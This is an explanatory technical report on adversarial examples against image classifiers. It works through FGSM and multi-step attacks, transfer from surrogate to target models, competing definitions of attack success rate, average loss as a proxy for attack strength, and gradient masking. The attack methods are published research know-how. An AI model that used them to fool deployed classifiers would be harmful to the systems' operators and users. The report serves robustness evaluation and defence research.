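# Average loss as an indirect measure of adversarial attack strength and transferability

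## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and the quantities measured

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, changed within a set limit so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog. Researchers found such inputs for linear spam filters in 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image networks have the same weakness. An example built against one model often causes an error on another. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker develop examples on their own model and then use them against one whose workings they have never seen.

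Researchers measure an attack's strength either by counting the errors it causes or by averaging the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Averaging the loss is more convenient, but it measures strength less directly than counting errors.

### From logits to loss

Take a classifier small enough to work through by hand. Its images have two pixels, with brightnesses *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, and it sorts them into cats, dogs and birds. For each class it computes a raw score, the logit:

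$$z_{\text{cat}} = 6a - 2b, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = -2a + 4b, \qquad z_{\text{bird}} = a - b.$$

For a cat image with *a* = *b* = 0.5, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The total is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for bird. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which here is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. It approaches zero as that probability approaches 1, and it has no upper limit. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, and 0.001 gives 6.91.

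The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 2 − 1 = 1. It is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the image, which cross-entropy alone does not always show. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses a two-class version, the log-odds that an image is fake minus the log-odds of the detector's decision threshold. For a fake image, a negative value means the detector has classified it as authentic.

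### Raising the loss within a budget

A gradient attack holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker first chooses a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under some norm. With the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than ε.

The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

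$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big).$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. The attack keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For the toy cat image the gradient is (−2.41, 1.56), so with ε = 0.1 the attacker darkens the first pixel to 0.4 and brightens the second to 0.6. The logits become 1.2, 1.6 and −0.2. Dog now has the largest logit, the loss has risen from 0.41 to 1.01, and the margin is −0.4. One of the networks that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked this way misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

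The attacker can also take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. If a step takes a pixel outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the edge, an operation called projection (or clipping, for the ℓ∞ norm). With steps of 0.04, the toy image's first pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38, and projection returns it to 0.4. The toy attacker gains nothing from the extra steps because the signs of the gradient never change. In a deep network they do change, and repeated steps usually reach a higher loss. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported error rates on ImageNet photographs of about 63–69% for the one-step attack and more than 99% for repeated steps towards the class that the model considered least likely.

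Neither procedure guarantees that the model will misclassify the image. Kurakin and colleagues therefore call the output a "candidate" adversarial image until the model has misclassified it. With half the budget (ε = 0.05), the toy image's loss rises to 0.65, but the classifier still classifies it as a cat.

### Surrogate and target

An attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute a gradient. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its weights.

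In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example with white-box access to a surrogate model, then submits it to a black-box target model that was not used to build it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, keep this separation strict by allowing the attacker a single surrogate and no queries to the target. Their algorithm starts from a random point within the budget and returns the image it passes through that has the best value of the attack's objective on the surrogate.

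Suppose the target is a second toy classifier with logits 5*a* − *b* for cat, 2*b* for dog and *a* − *b* for bird. Its logits on the clean image match the surrogate's.

| Image and model | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, either model | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| ε = 0.05, surrogate | 1.6, 1.3, −0.1 | 0.520 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
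| ε = 0.1, surrogate | 1.2, 1.6, −0.2 | 0.365 | 1.01 | −0.4 |
| ε = 0.1, target | 1.4, 1.2, −0.2 | 0.495 | 0.70 | 0.2 |

The finished example has a loss of 1.01 on the surrogate model and 0.70 on the target model. The attack raised the target's loss by about 70% without changing its answer. The example therefore transfers if transferability means a higher loss on the unseen model, but not if it means misclassification.

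In this report, "surrogate" always refers to a model. In statistics, a "surrogate loss" is a smooth function that replaces the count of errors, which has no useful gradient because it stays flat under small changes to the image and then jumps. Such a function is called a "stand-in loss" here to avoid confusion. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mix the two senses when they write "surrogate objective" for the loss on the surrogate model.

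"Risk" also has different meanings in different works. In *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that share fewer adversarial examples, "risk" means the error rate and "empirical risk" means the mean loss. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral thesis that builds on the same line of work, uses "risk" to mean the mean loss.

### Which way is stronger

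In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any wrong answer by raising the loss on the correct label, so a higher loss means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause one particular answer by lowering the loss on that answer, so a lower loss means a stronger attack. Here the plus sign in the formula above becomes a minus, and the target label replaces the correct one.

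The toy example shows why a loss should be reported with the label used to compute it. On the surrogate, the loss on "cat" rose from 0.41 to 1.01 while the loss on "dog" fell from 1.41 to 0.61, so the attack succeeds whether the attacker wanted any misclassification or specifically "dog". The loss on "bird" was 2.41 both before and after, so the attack made no progress toward that label.

Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer in practice, and the budget matters as much as the goal. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested OPS, an attack designed to transfer, from an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate to three other image classifiers. With a budget of 16/255 (sixteen steps on the 255-step brightness scale), OPS made the classifiers mislabel 71.9% of images on average, compared with 14.3% at 4/255. At the larger budget, it produced a specific wrong label for 11.7% of images. They suspect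 that large budgets inflate untargeted rates by degrading the image, which would lower any model's accuracy whether or not the models share a weakness.

### Attack success rate and its denominators

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that cause the intended error. Authors disagree about which examples to include when calculating it. The table below gives invented results for an untargeted attack on 100 images, grouped by which models classified them correctly before the attack.

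| Right before the attack | Images | Both wrong after | Only surrogate wrong after | Only target wrong after | Neither wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 80 | 24 | 36 | 4 | 16 |
| Surrogate only | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Target only | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 39 | 39 | 6 | 16 |

The success rate over all inputs is 45%, because the target misclassifies 39 + 6 = 45 of the 100 altered images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of over a hundred transfer attacks, defines the rate this way. So does *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, which explicitly includes examples that failed on the surrogate in the denominator. The weakness of this definition is that it counts images the target already misclassified before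 they were altered, which make up 15 of the 45 in the table.

One denominator is the number of inputs the target classified correctly before the attack. Here that is 85 images, and the target now gets 30 of them wrong, a rate of 35.3%. Mamede and colleagues use this denominator to separate errors the attack caused from errors the target already made. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image recognition, calls the same fraction the "fooling rate".

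The fooling rate can also be computed over only the examples that fooled the surrogate. The surrogate misclassifies 78 of the altered images, and the target misclassifies 39 of those, so the rate is 50%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses "fooling rate" in both senses. Its glossary defines the term as the share of images that the target misclassifies, while its section on evaluation counts only examples that fooled the surrogate. A reader who confused the two would be off by five points here, and by far more for an attack that rarely works on its own surrogate.

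Some of these differences disappear if the researcher starts only with images that every model gets right. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) does this with 5,000 ImageNet images per experiment, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues use 500. In the table, this leaves the 80 images in the top row, and the target gets 28 of them (35%) wrong after the attack. The selected images are probably easier than average, and the set changes whenever a new model is added to the comparison.

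### Joint, conditional and normalised rates

Two stricter definitions count only the images that both models classified correctly before the attack and misclassify after it. There are 24 such images. *TRS* defines transferability as the joint probability of these conditions, which is 24 out of 100, or 24%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny instead defines it as the probability that the target is wrong after the attack, given that both models were right before it and the surrogate is wrong after it. This is 24 out of 60, or 40%.

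He objects that the joint version mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and with the attack's performance on the surrogate. If the attack succeeds on only 30 of the 80 images instead of 60, and two in five of those successes still transfer, the joint rate halves to 12% while the conditional rate stays at 40%. The lower bound that *TRS* proves for targeted attacks shows the same dependence. It starts from the attack's guaranteed success rate on the surrogate and subtracts both models' error rates before any term for the similarity of the models appears.

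The joint rate is still useful because it measures how often an attack that starts from a clean image ends with both models misclassifying the result. The conditional rate also has a weakness. A poor attack may succeed on the surrogate only for the most fragile images, which are plausibly the ones on which the target fails too, so a worse attack could have a higher rate. Both definitions also leave out the four images in the top row that the target got wrong and the surrogate got right, even though an attacker would count them as successes.

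Wang, Zheng and colleagues address a different problem, which is that some targets are harder to attack than others, whatever the method. They divide the transfer success rate by the target's white-box rate, which is the success rate of the same attack when the attacker builds the examples on the target itself. If such examples succeed on 56 of the 80 images in the top row, the white-box rate is 70% and the normalised transfer rate is 35/70 = 0.5.

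The correction can remove an apparent difference in transferability. In tests on classifiers trained on adversarial examples, a standard many-step attack transferred from ConvNeXt-B to Swin-B 5.0% of the time, but from Swin-B to ConvNeXt-B only 2.2% of the time. The white-box rates were 32.4% for Swin-B and 14.2% for ConvNeXt-B. Dividing each transfer rate by the target model's white-box rate gives about 0.15 in both directions.

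The normalised rate can also make a weak attack look strong. OPS transferred from Swin-B to ConvNeXt-B 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the standard attack. But its white-box rate on ConvNeXt-B was only 4.4%, and dividing by that gives a normalised rate of 0.36, more than twice the standard attack's. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing targets under one attack, but poor for comparing attacks.

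### Averages over inputs and averages over models

For *n* adversarial examples $x'_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the average loss on a target model *G* is

$$\bar{\ell}_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_G(x'_i, y_i).$$

This is an average over inputs, for one surrogate and one target. Many papers then average over models as well and report a single number. Papers also average success rates this way. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) computes a rate for every attack and every ordered pair of different models, then takes the plain mean. With five detectors and three attacks, that is a mean of 60 rates. The headline figure in *SAIPAS* is a third kind of average, a mean over classes, in which a class with few images counts as much as a class with many.

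An attack's average success rate depends on which models are included. Wang, Ge and colleagues report each attack's average over 13 models, including the ResNet-50 surrogate on which they built the examples. The one-step attack averages 30.3% and its many-step version 27.7%. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, so the gap grows from 2.6 to 7.0 percentage points. The gap is smaller with the surrogate included because the many-step attack had a white-box success rate of 99.6% on it.

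Averaging over surrogates can conceal even more. Mamede and colleagues built examples on each of 60 deepfake detectors and tried them on all the others. Averaged over surrogates, AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, succeeded 7.21% of the time. When they counted an image as a success if an AutoAttack example from any of the other 59 detectors worked on it, the mean rate rose to 91.90%. It was 64.48% when they also counted successes from a second attack but excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or whose training data included all the manipulated images used to train the target. These two higher rates are upper bounds, since an attacker without feedback from the target cannot know which surrogate to pick for each image. The 7.21% is what an attacker could expect from a surrogate chosen at random, so it is a poor measure of how safe the target is.

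## Why loss is used to measure attack strength

Attacks already compute the loss, because searching for errors directly is impractical. Most of the argument for using loss to measure attack strength follows from this.

### A function that an attack can climb

The count of errors has no useful gradient, but cross-entropy does. Suppose the attacker darkens the first pixel of the toy cat image and brightens the second by the same amount, *t*. The margin is then 1 − 14*t*, so the classifier's answer changes from cat to dog at *t* = 1/14, about 0.071. The count stays at 0 until then, but cross-entropy rises from the start, so its gradient on the clean image already points towards the error. Some attacks use only the model's final answers, but they need many more queries, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences.

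Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat both attack and defence as problems about loss. The attacker looks for the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss, and the defender looks for model weights θ that make this highest loss small on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

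Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples to reduce its average loss under attack, so researchers who use this method already have that loss value.

Loss can stand in for attack strength only if a higher loss means a stronger attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss with this property "consistent". They broke or weakened all thirteen published defences they examined, and the need for a consistent loss was one of the lessons they drew from five of them. An attack that uses an inconsistent loss can fail even if it finds the maximum of that loss. For example, if a defence rejects suspicious images, a loss that ignores the rejection step can keep rising on an image the defence will reject.

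### A record of the attack's progress

A multi-step attack evaluates the model at every step, so recording the loss takes almost no extra computation. Some attacks also use the loss to adjust their steps. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with attacks that use a fixed step size by plotting the average loss on 1,000 test images and the model's accuracy under attack. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss in every comparison and almost always lowered accuracy the most.

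The loss is even more important to an attacker who can query a model but cannot compute gradients. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, studied attacks that receive only a loss value for each query. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with a guess about whether to brighten or darken each pixel. It reverses the guess for the whole image, then for each half, each quarter and so on, and undoes any reversal that lowers the loss.

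The same figures plot average loss and success rate against the number of queries, for four attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Two of the older attacks, NES and ZO-SignSGD, both failed on 37% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under an ℓ∞ budget. Their final success rates were therefore the same, but NES needed an average of 313 queries per success and ZO-SignSGD needed only 161. A curve of progress against queries is useful for showing such a difference. But each attack stopped at its first success, so an image added no further loss once the model had misclassified it. The average loss in these plots therefore partly repeats the success rate.

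### When the success rate is stuck

Suppose two untargeted attacks each fool a classifier on all 1,000 test images. After attack A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 on every image, and after attack B it gives 0.001. Both success rates are 100%, but the average losses are 1.20 and 6.91. The difference could matter if something such as image compression later weakens the perturbations, because B's examples would probably still fool the model more often. Someone who only wants this model to misclassify these exact images would do equally well with either attack.

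Success rates near 0% also make attacks hard to compare. Suppose an attacker wants a 1,000-class model to give one particular wrong label, which starts with a probability of 0.00001 (a loss of 11.51). On a typical image, attack C raises the probability to 0.001 (a loss of 6.91) and attack D raises it to 0.1 (a loss of 2.30). If the correct class still has the highest probability on nearly every image, C might succeed twice in 1,000 attempts and D once. That difference is too small to rank the attacks, but D's lower loss suggests that it is much closer to working and that a larger budget might be enough.

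This is the strongest practical reason to track loss while developing an attack, but it applies only to the model on which the researcher measures the loss. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, found that loss on the surrogate model could keep improving after success on the target had stalled.

### Sampling error

A success rate of *p* measured on *n* images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

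which is about 1.6 percentage points at 50% on 1,000 images. If two attacks each get their own sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so 52% against 50% could easily be chance.

Testing both attacks on the same images usually reduces the standard error of the difference between their success rates. Suppose the first attack succeeds on 30 images where the second fails, and the second succeeds on 10 where the first fails. The difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is now only about 0.6 points, because the images on which the attacks agree no longer add noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends comparing attacks image by image, although mainly to catch attacks that are failing.

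Published averages don't show how many images each attack fooled that the other missed. In one comparison by Mądry and colleagues, two versions of an attack left accuracies of 94.0% and 93.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The gap is about ten images. If one version fooled ten extra images and the two otherwise agreed, the ranking is fairly secure. If the first version fooled 110 images that the second missed, and the second fooled 100 that the first missed, the ranking could easily be chance.

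The standard error of a mean loss is the standard deviation of the losses divided by √*n*. The invented example below compares two attacks, each on its own sample of 1,000 images. In the last row, ten images in each sample have a loss of 40 and the other 990 have losses typical of the row above.

| Measure | Attack E | Attack F | Difference | Standard error of difference | Difference in standard errors |
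|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 52% | 2 points | 2.2 points | 0.9 |
| Mean loss, standard deviation 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| Mean loss with a long tail, standard deviation 4.0 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 |

In the middle row, the loss separates the attacks far better than the success rate does because it reflects how far each image moved, not just which side of the boundary it ended on. This works when most images move by a similar amount. In the last row, 1% of the images raise the standard deviation fourfold, and most of the advantage disappears. Five more such images in one sample would shift its mean by about 0.19, nearly the whole difference between the attacks. The median loss, or a plot of all the losses, would be less sensitive to them. Even when the difference in mean loss is reliable, the attack with the higher mean may fool fewer images.

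### The loss reached is a lower bound

A researcher who uses the loss to judge a model, and not just to rank attacks on it, needs a further premise. The loss that the attack reached must be close to the highest loss possible within the budget. All that is certain is that

$$\ell(x'_{\text{attack}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y).$$

*A2* (2022), a paper on adversarial training, points out that finding the maximum loss is NP-hard. No known efficient method always finds it, so a low loss may mean either that the model is robust or that the search failed. This is less of a problem when ranking attacks on a single model, because an attack that reaches a higher loss than another on the same image has found a worse input, even if neither has found the maximum.

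Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that the premise often holds. For five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran a multi-step attack from 100,000 random starting points within the budget, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

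Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence than it seems, because every restart uses the same search. When Croce and Hein attacked robust models from Mądry and colleagues, runs with a fixed step size tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached, whatever the step size. The practical error still seems to have been small for these models. Mądry and colleagues had published one MNIST model and one CIFAR-10 model as public challenges. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that, by February 2019, the best white-box attacks had reduced accuracy to 88.56% on MNIST and 44.71% on CIFAR-10, about one percentage point lower than the standard multi-step attack with restarts had.

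The premise failed badly for another kind of adversarial training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied models trained against one-step attacks. Such a model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface that curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step goes in a poor direction. To find out which had happened, they compared the losses reached by a one-step and a multi-step attack on 1,000 images. The ratio of one-step to multi-step loss was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and 7% for an adversarially trained version. (They write that the attack got "within 19%" of the optimum, but the drop to 7% means the attack did worse only if the figures are shares of the multi-step loss.) The multi-step loss is a lower bound on the maximum loss, so the one-step attack's true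 share of the maximum may be smaller still.

The error rates confirm that the search failed. The table gives the share of 10,000 images that each version misclassified after a one-step attack.

| Where the attacker built the examples | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| On the model itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| On Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Training cut the error rate by 43 points when measured with the direct attack, but by 7.5 points when measured with the transferred attack. An attacker with full access to the trained model should do at least as well as one without it, but here the direct attack did worse. The gradient was larger on average for the trained model (0.17 against 0.10), so it had not vanished, but it pointed in unhelpful directions.

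### Images with almost zero loss

The search can also fail because the gradient does vanish. For an image with correct label *y*, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

Each weight in this sum is at most 1 − *p_y* in size. As the probability the model gives the correct answer approaches 1, the loss and the gradient both shrink towards zero, and rounding errors become large relative to them.

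Suppose the toy classifier's weights were all 110 times larger. It would still give the same answer for every image, but the logits for the clean cat image would be 220, 110 and 0. The probability of dog would be about 10⁻⁴⁸, which standard 32-bit arithmetic would round to zero. The computed gradient would then be exactly zero, so the one-step attack would leave the image unchanged and record a loss of 0. But the altered image from before, with pixels of 0.4 and 0.6, would still be within the budget of 0.1, and the classifier would still call it a dog, with a loss of 44.

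Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found this problem in undefended networks. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. A direct one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy to 14.04%. Adversarial examples built on a surrogate with the same architecture and starting weights, but trained separately with weight decay, reduced it to 13.22%, so the transferred attack was slightly stronger than the direct one.

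A gap of 0.82 points is weak evidence by itself. If the accuracies are for all 10,000 images in the usual CIFAR-10 test set, the gap is less than two standard errors, ignoring the added precision from testing on the same images. Lee and Chandrakasan got more convincing evidence from a second experiment on the images that were still classified correctly after the direct attack. They replaced the correct class in the loss with the second most likely class and moved each image to lower that loss. The loss is large when the model gives a class a low probability, so its gradient is usable. Accuracy fell to 3.08%. More than three-quarters of the images that had seemed robust had an adversarial example within the budget, and one step in a better direction was enough to find it.

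They also compared the images on which the original attack succeeded and failed.

| Average over images | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Size of gradient | 2.0686 | 0.0339 |
| Margin | 7.20 | 18.73 |

These must be losses on the images before the attack. When a model misclassifies an image, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69, far above 0.0643. The table therefore describes which images the attack failed on, not how much loss it caused. The losses also have a long tail. With ten classes, a margin of 18.73 gives a loss below 10⁻⁷, yet the mean loss for the failed attacks is more than ten thousand times larger, so a few images with small margins must account for nearly all of that mean.

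A multi-step attack left this network with only 0.24% accuracy, so the problem would have misled few people who used such an attack. But on a network four times as wide, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, changing the label lowered accuracy under a multi-step attack by 19.62 points. In another test with the same budget, the widest network appeared 10.14 points more accurate under attack than the narrowest. The gap shrank to 0.41 points after Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for zero loss and for a separate problem with non-smooth layers. Anyone relying on the uncorrected attack would have concluded that widening the network made it much more robust.

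### How researchers check for failed searches

For small networks, verification software can sometimes compute exactly how many images have no adversarial example within the budget. Lee and Chandrakasan used one such result to check their attacks. On an MNIST network trained to be provably robust, the exact figure was 52.40%. The standard multi-step attack found no adversarial example for 54.96% of the images, and their corrected version found none for 54.09%, so the corrected attack still missed adversarial examples for about 1.7% of the images. Exact verification is too slow for most large models.

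The usual alternative is to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, also from Croce and Hein, combines two versions of Auto-PGD with an older white-box attack and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 models. Over 43 models, changing only Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to the rescaling-invariant loss reduced average accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%.

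AutoAttack reports accuracy, which avoids having to compare attacks that maximise different losses. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call AutoAttack the de facto standard in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, but object that combining attacks takes a lot of computation and does not explain why cross-entropy fails. They trace the failure to rounding and underflow, and propose rescaling the logits at each step to limit the error.

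Researchers also look for signs that the search has failed. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, multi-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, and transferred attacks should succeed less often than direct ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses a similar check, verifying that its defence is more robust to a black-box attack than to white-box ones. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) checks the loss itself, which should rise steadily as the budget grows.

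A model can pass these tests and still be much weaker than it appears. The network that Lee and Chandrakasan studied failed the transfer test by only 0.82 points. With a slightly worse surrogate, it would have passed, even though the direct attack overstated its accuracy by at least 11 points.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned several such checks into automatic tests. One flags any image whose gradient is zero. Another flags an attack as stopped too early if its best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps. A third catches attacks that find an adversarial example but then return a later input that the model classifies correctly, a fault the team found in four widely used software libraries.

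If the loss is still improving when the attack ends, the attack needed more steps, but a flat loss does not show that it found the maximum. In the toy classifier with enlarged weights, the loss would stay at zero however many steps the attacker took. Pintor and colleagues therefore also run the attack with no limit on the perturbation size. Some image of another class is then always within reach, so if the attack still fails, the problem is in the search. They caution that a model that passes every test may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

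## Loss on an unseen model as a definition of transferability

Most researchers say that an adversarial example transfers when the target model misclassifies it. Wang, Ge and colleagues, for example, define transferability as the ability to deceive models that the attacker never used. Two theoretical papers define it by loss instead. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses the loss on a single target. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected loss over a distribution of possible targets. Defining transferability by loss lets both groups derive formulas for what makes an attack transfer. It also means that an example can become more transferable without fooling more models.

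### Loss on a single target

Demontis and colleagues consider classifiers with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The classifier computes a score *f*(*x*), and the sign of the score is its answer. Their loss is minus the correct label times the score:

$$\ell(x, y) = -y\,f(x).$$

If the correct label is +1, a score of 3 gives a loss of −3 and a score of −3 gives a loss of 3. The loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

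The attacker builds a perturbation $\hat\delta$ on a surrogate model. Its transferability, *T*, is the loss it causes on the target:

$$T = \ell(x + \hat\delta,\, y).$$

To find out what *T* depends on, Demontis and colleagues approximate the target's loss near the clean input by a straight line. If *g* is the gradient of the target's loss at the clean input, then

$$T \approx \ell(x, y) + \hat\delta^{\top} g.$$

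The last term multiplies the change in each pixel by the rate at which that pixel affects the loss, then adds up the results. The attacker does not know *g* and has only the surrogate's gradient, $\hat g$. Suppose the budget uses the ℓ2 norm, which limits the straight-line distance between the clean and altered inputs. The attacker's best move is then to go the full distance ε in the direction of $\hat g$:

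$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}.$$

Substituting this into the approximation gives the increase in the target's loss:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\,\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out because the attacker uses only its direction. Since a cosine is at most 1, the increase cannot exceed ε‖*g*‖₂, which is what the attacker would get by building the example on the target itself.

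Suppose the target's loss on a clean input is −1, its gradient has size 2, the budget is 1 and the cosine is 0.3. The transferred attack raises the loss by 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, to −0.4, so the target still classifies the input correctly. A direct attack raises the loss by 2, to +1, and succeeds. The transferred attack fails despite achieving 30% of the direct attack's increase. On this input, it would fail with any cosine below 0.5.

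A cosine of 0.3 is still far better than chance. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√784, or ±0.036. Random noise of the same size would therefore change the loss in this example by only about 0.07, and would be as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The formula contains two of the three quantities that Demontis and colleagues use to explain transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, which does not depend on the surrogate. If the gradient in the example above had size 4 instead of 2, the same poorly aligned attack would raise the loss by 1.2, to +0.2, and the target would misclassify the input. A high *T* may therefore mean only that the target is easy to attack.

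Gradient alignment, the cosine in the formula, measures how well the attack transfers separately from how sensitive the target is. It equals the loss increase from the transferred attack divided by the loss increase from the direct attack, so the target's gradient size cancels out. It is the loss equivalent of dividing the transfer success rate by the target's white-box success rate. An attacker cannot compute gradient alignment in a black-box setting.

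The toy classifiers from the first section show why the distinction matters. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so alignment depends on whether the signs match. At the clean cat image, the surrogate's gradient is (−2.41, 1.56) and the target's is (−1.58, 0.73). Both signs match, so a one-step attack on the target itself would have produced the same image. The transferred example failed to fool the target because the target's gradient is smaller, and a better surrogate would not have helped.

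The third quantity is the variability of the loss landscape. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)\big]^2.$$

If five training samples give a loss of −1 at some point and five give −3, the variance there is 1. The argument against high variance is that an attack climbs to a peak in the surrogate's loss, and a peak that moves whenever the training data change is unlikely to be in the same place on the target. This is plausible, but the variance does not appear in the formula for the loss increase. It is a separate reason to expect some surrogates to work better than others, and it needs experimental support.

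The straight-line approximation is most accurate when the perturbation is small or the loss curves only slightly. For the toy target, it predicts a loss of 0.41 + 0.1 × (1.58 + 0.73) = 0.64 after the attack, against a true value of 0.70. For the surrogate, it predicts 0.80, against a true value of 1.01. The error can be larger in deep networks, where the gradient changes direction as the attack proceeds. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine between the gradients of surrogate and target models during a many-step attack. After some initial steps, the gradients could become less and less aligned, so the cosine at the clean input may overstate how well the rest of the attack will transfer.

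The upper limit ε‖*g*‖₂ can also fail in practice, because it relies on a direct attack making full use of the target's gradient. A direct attack cannot do this when the gradient has almost vanished, as happened on many images in the network that Lee and Chandrakasan trained without weight decay.

### Experiments on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits and Android malware. Although they define transferability by loss, they measured errors in both experiments.

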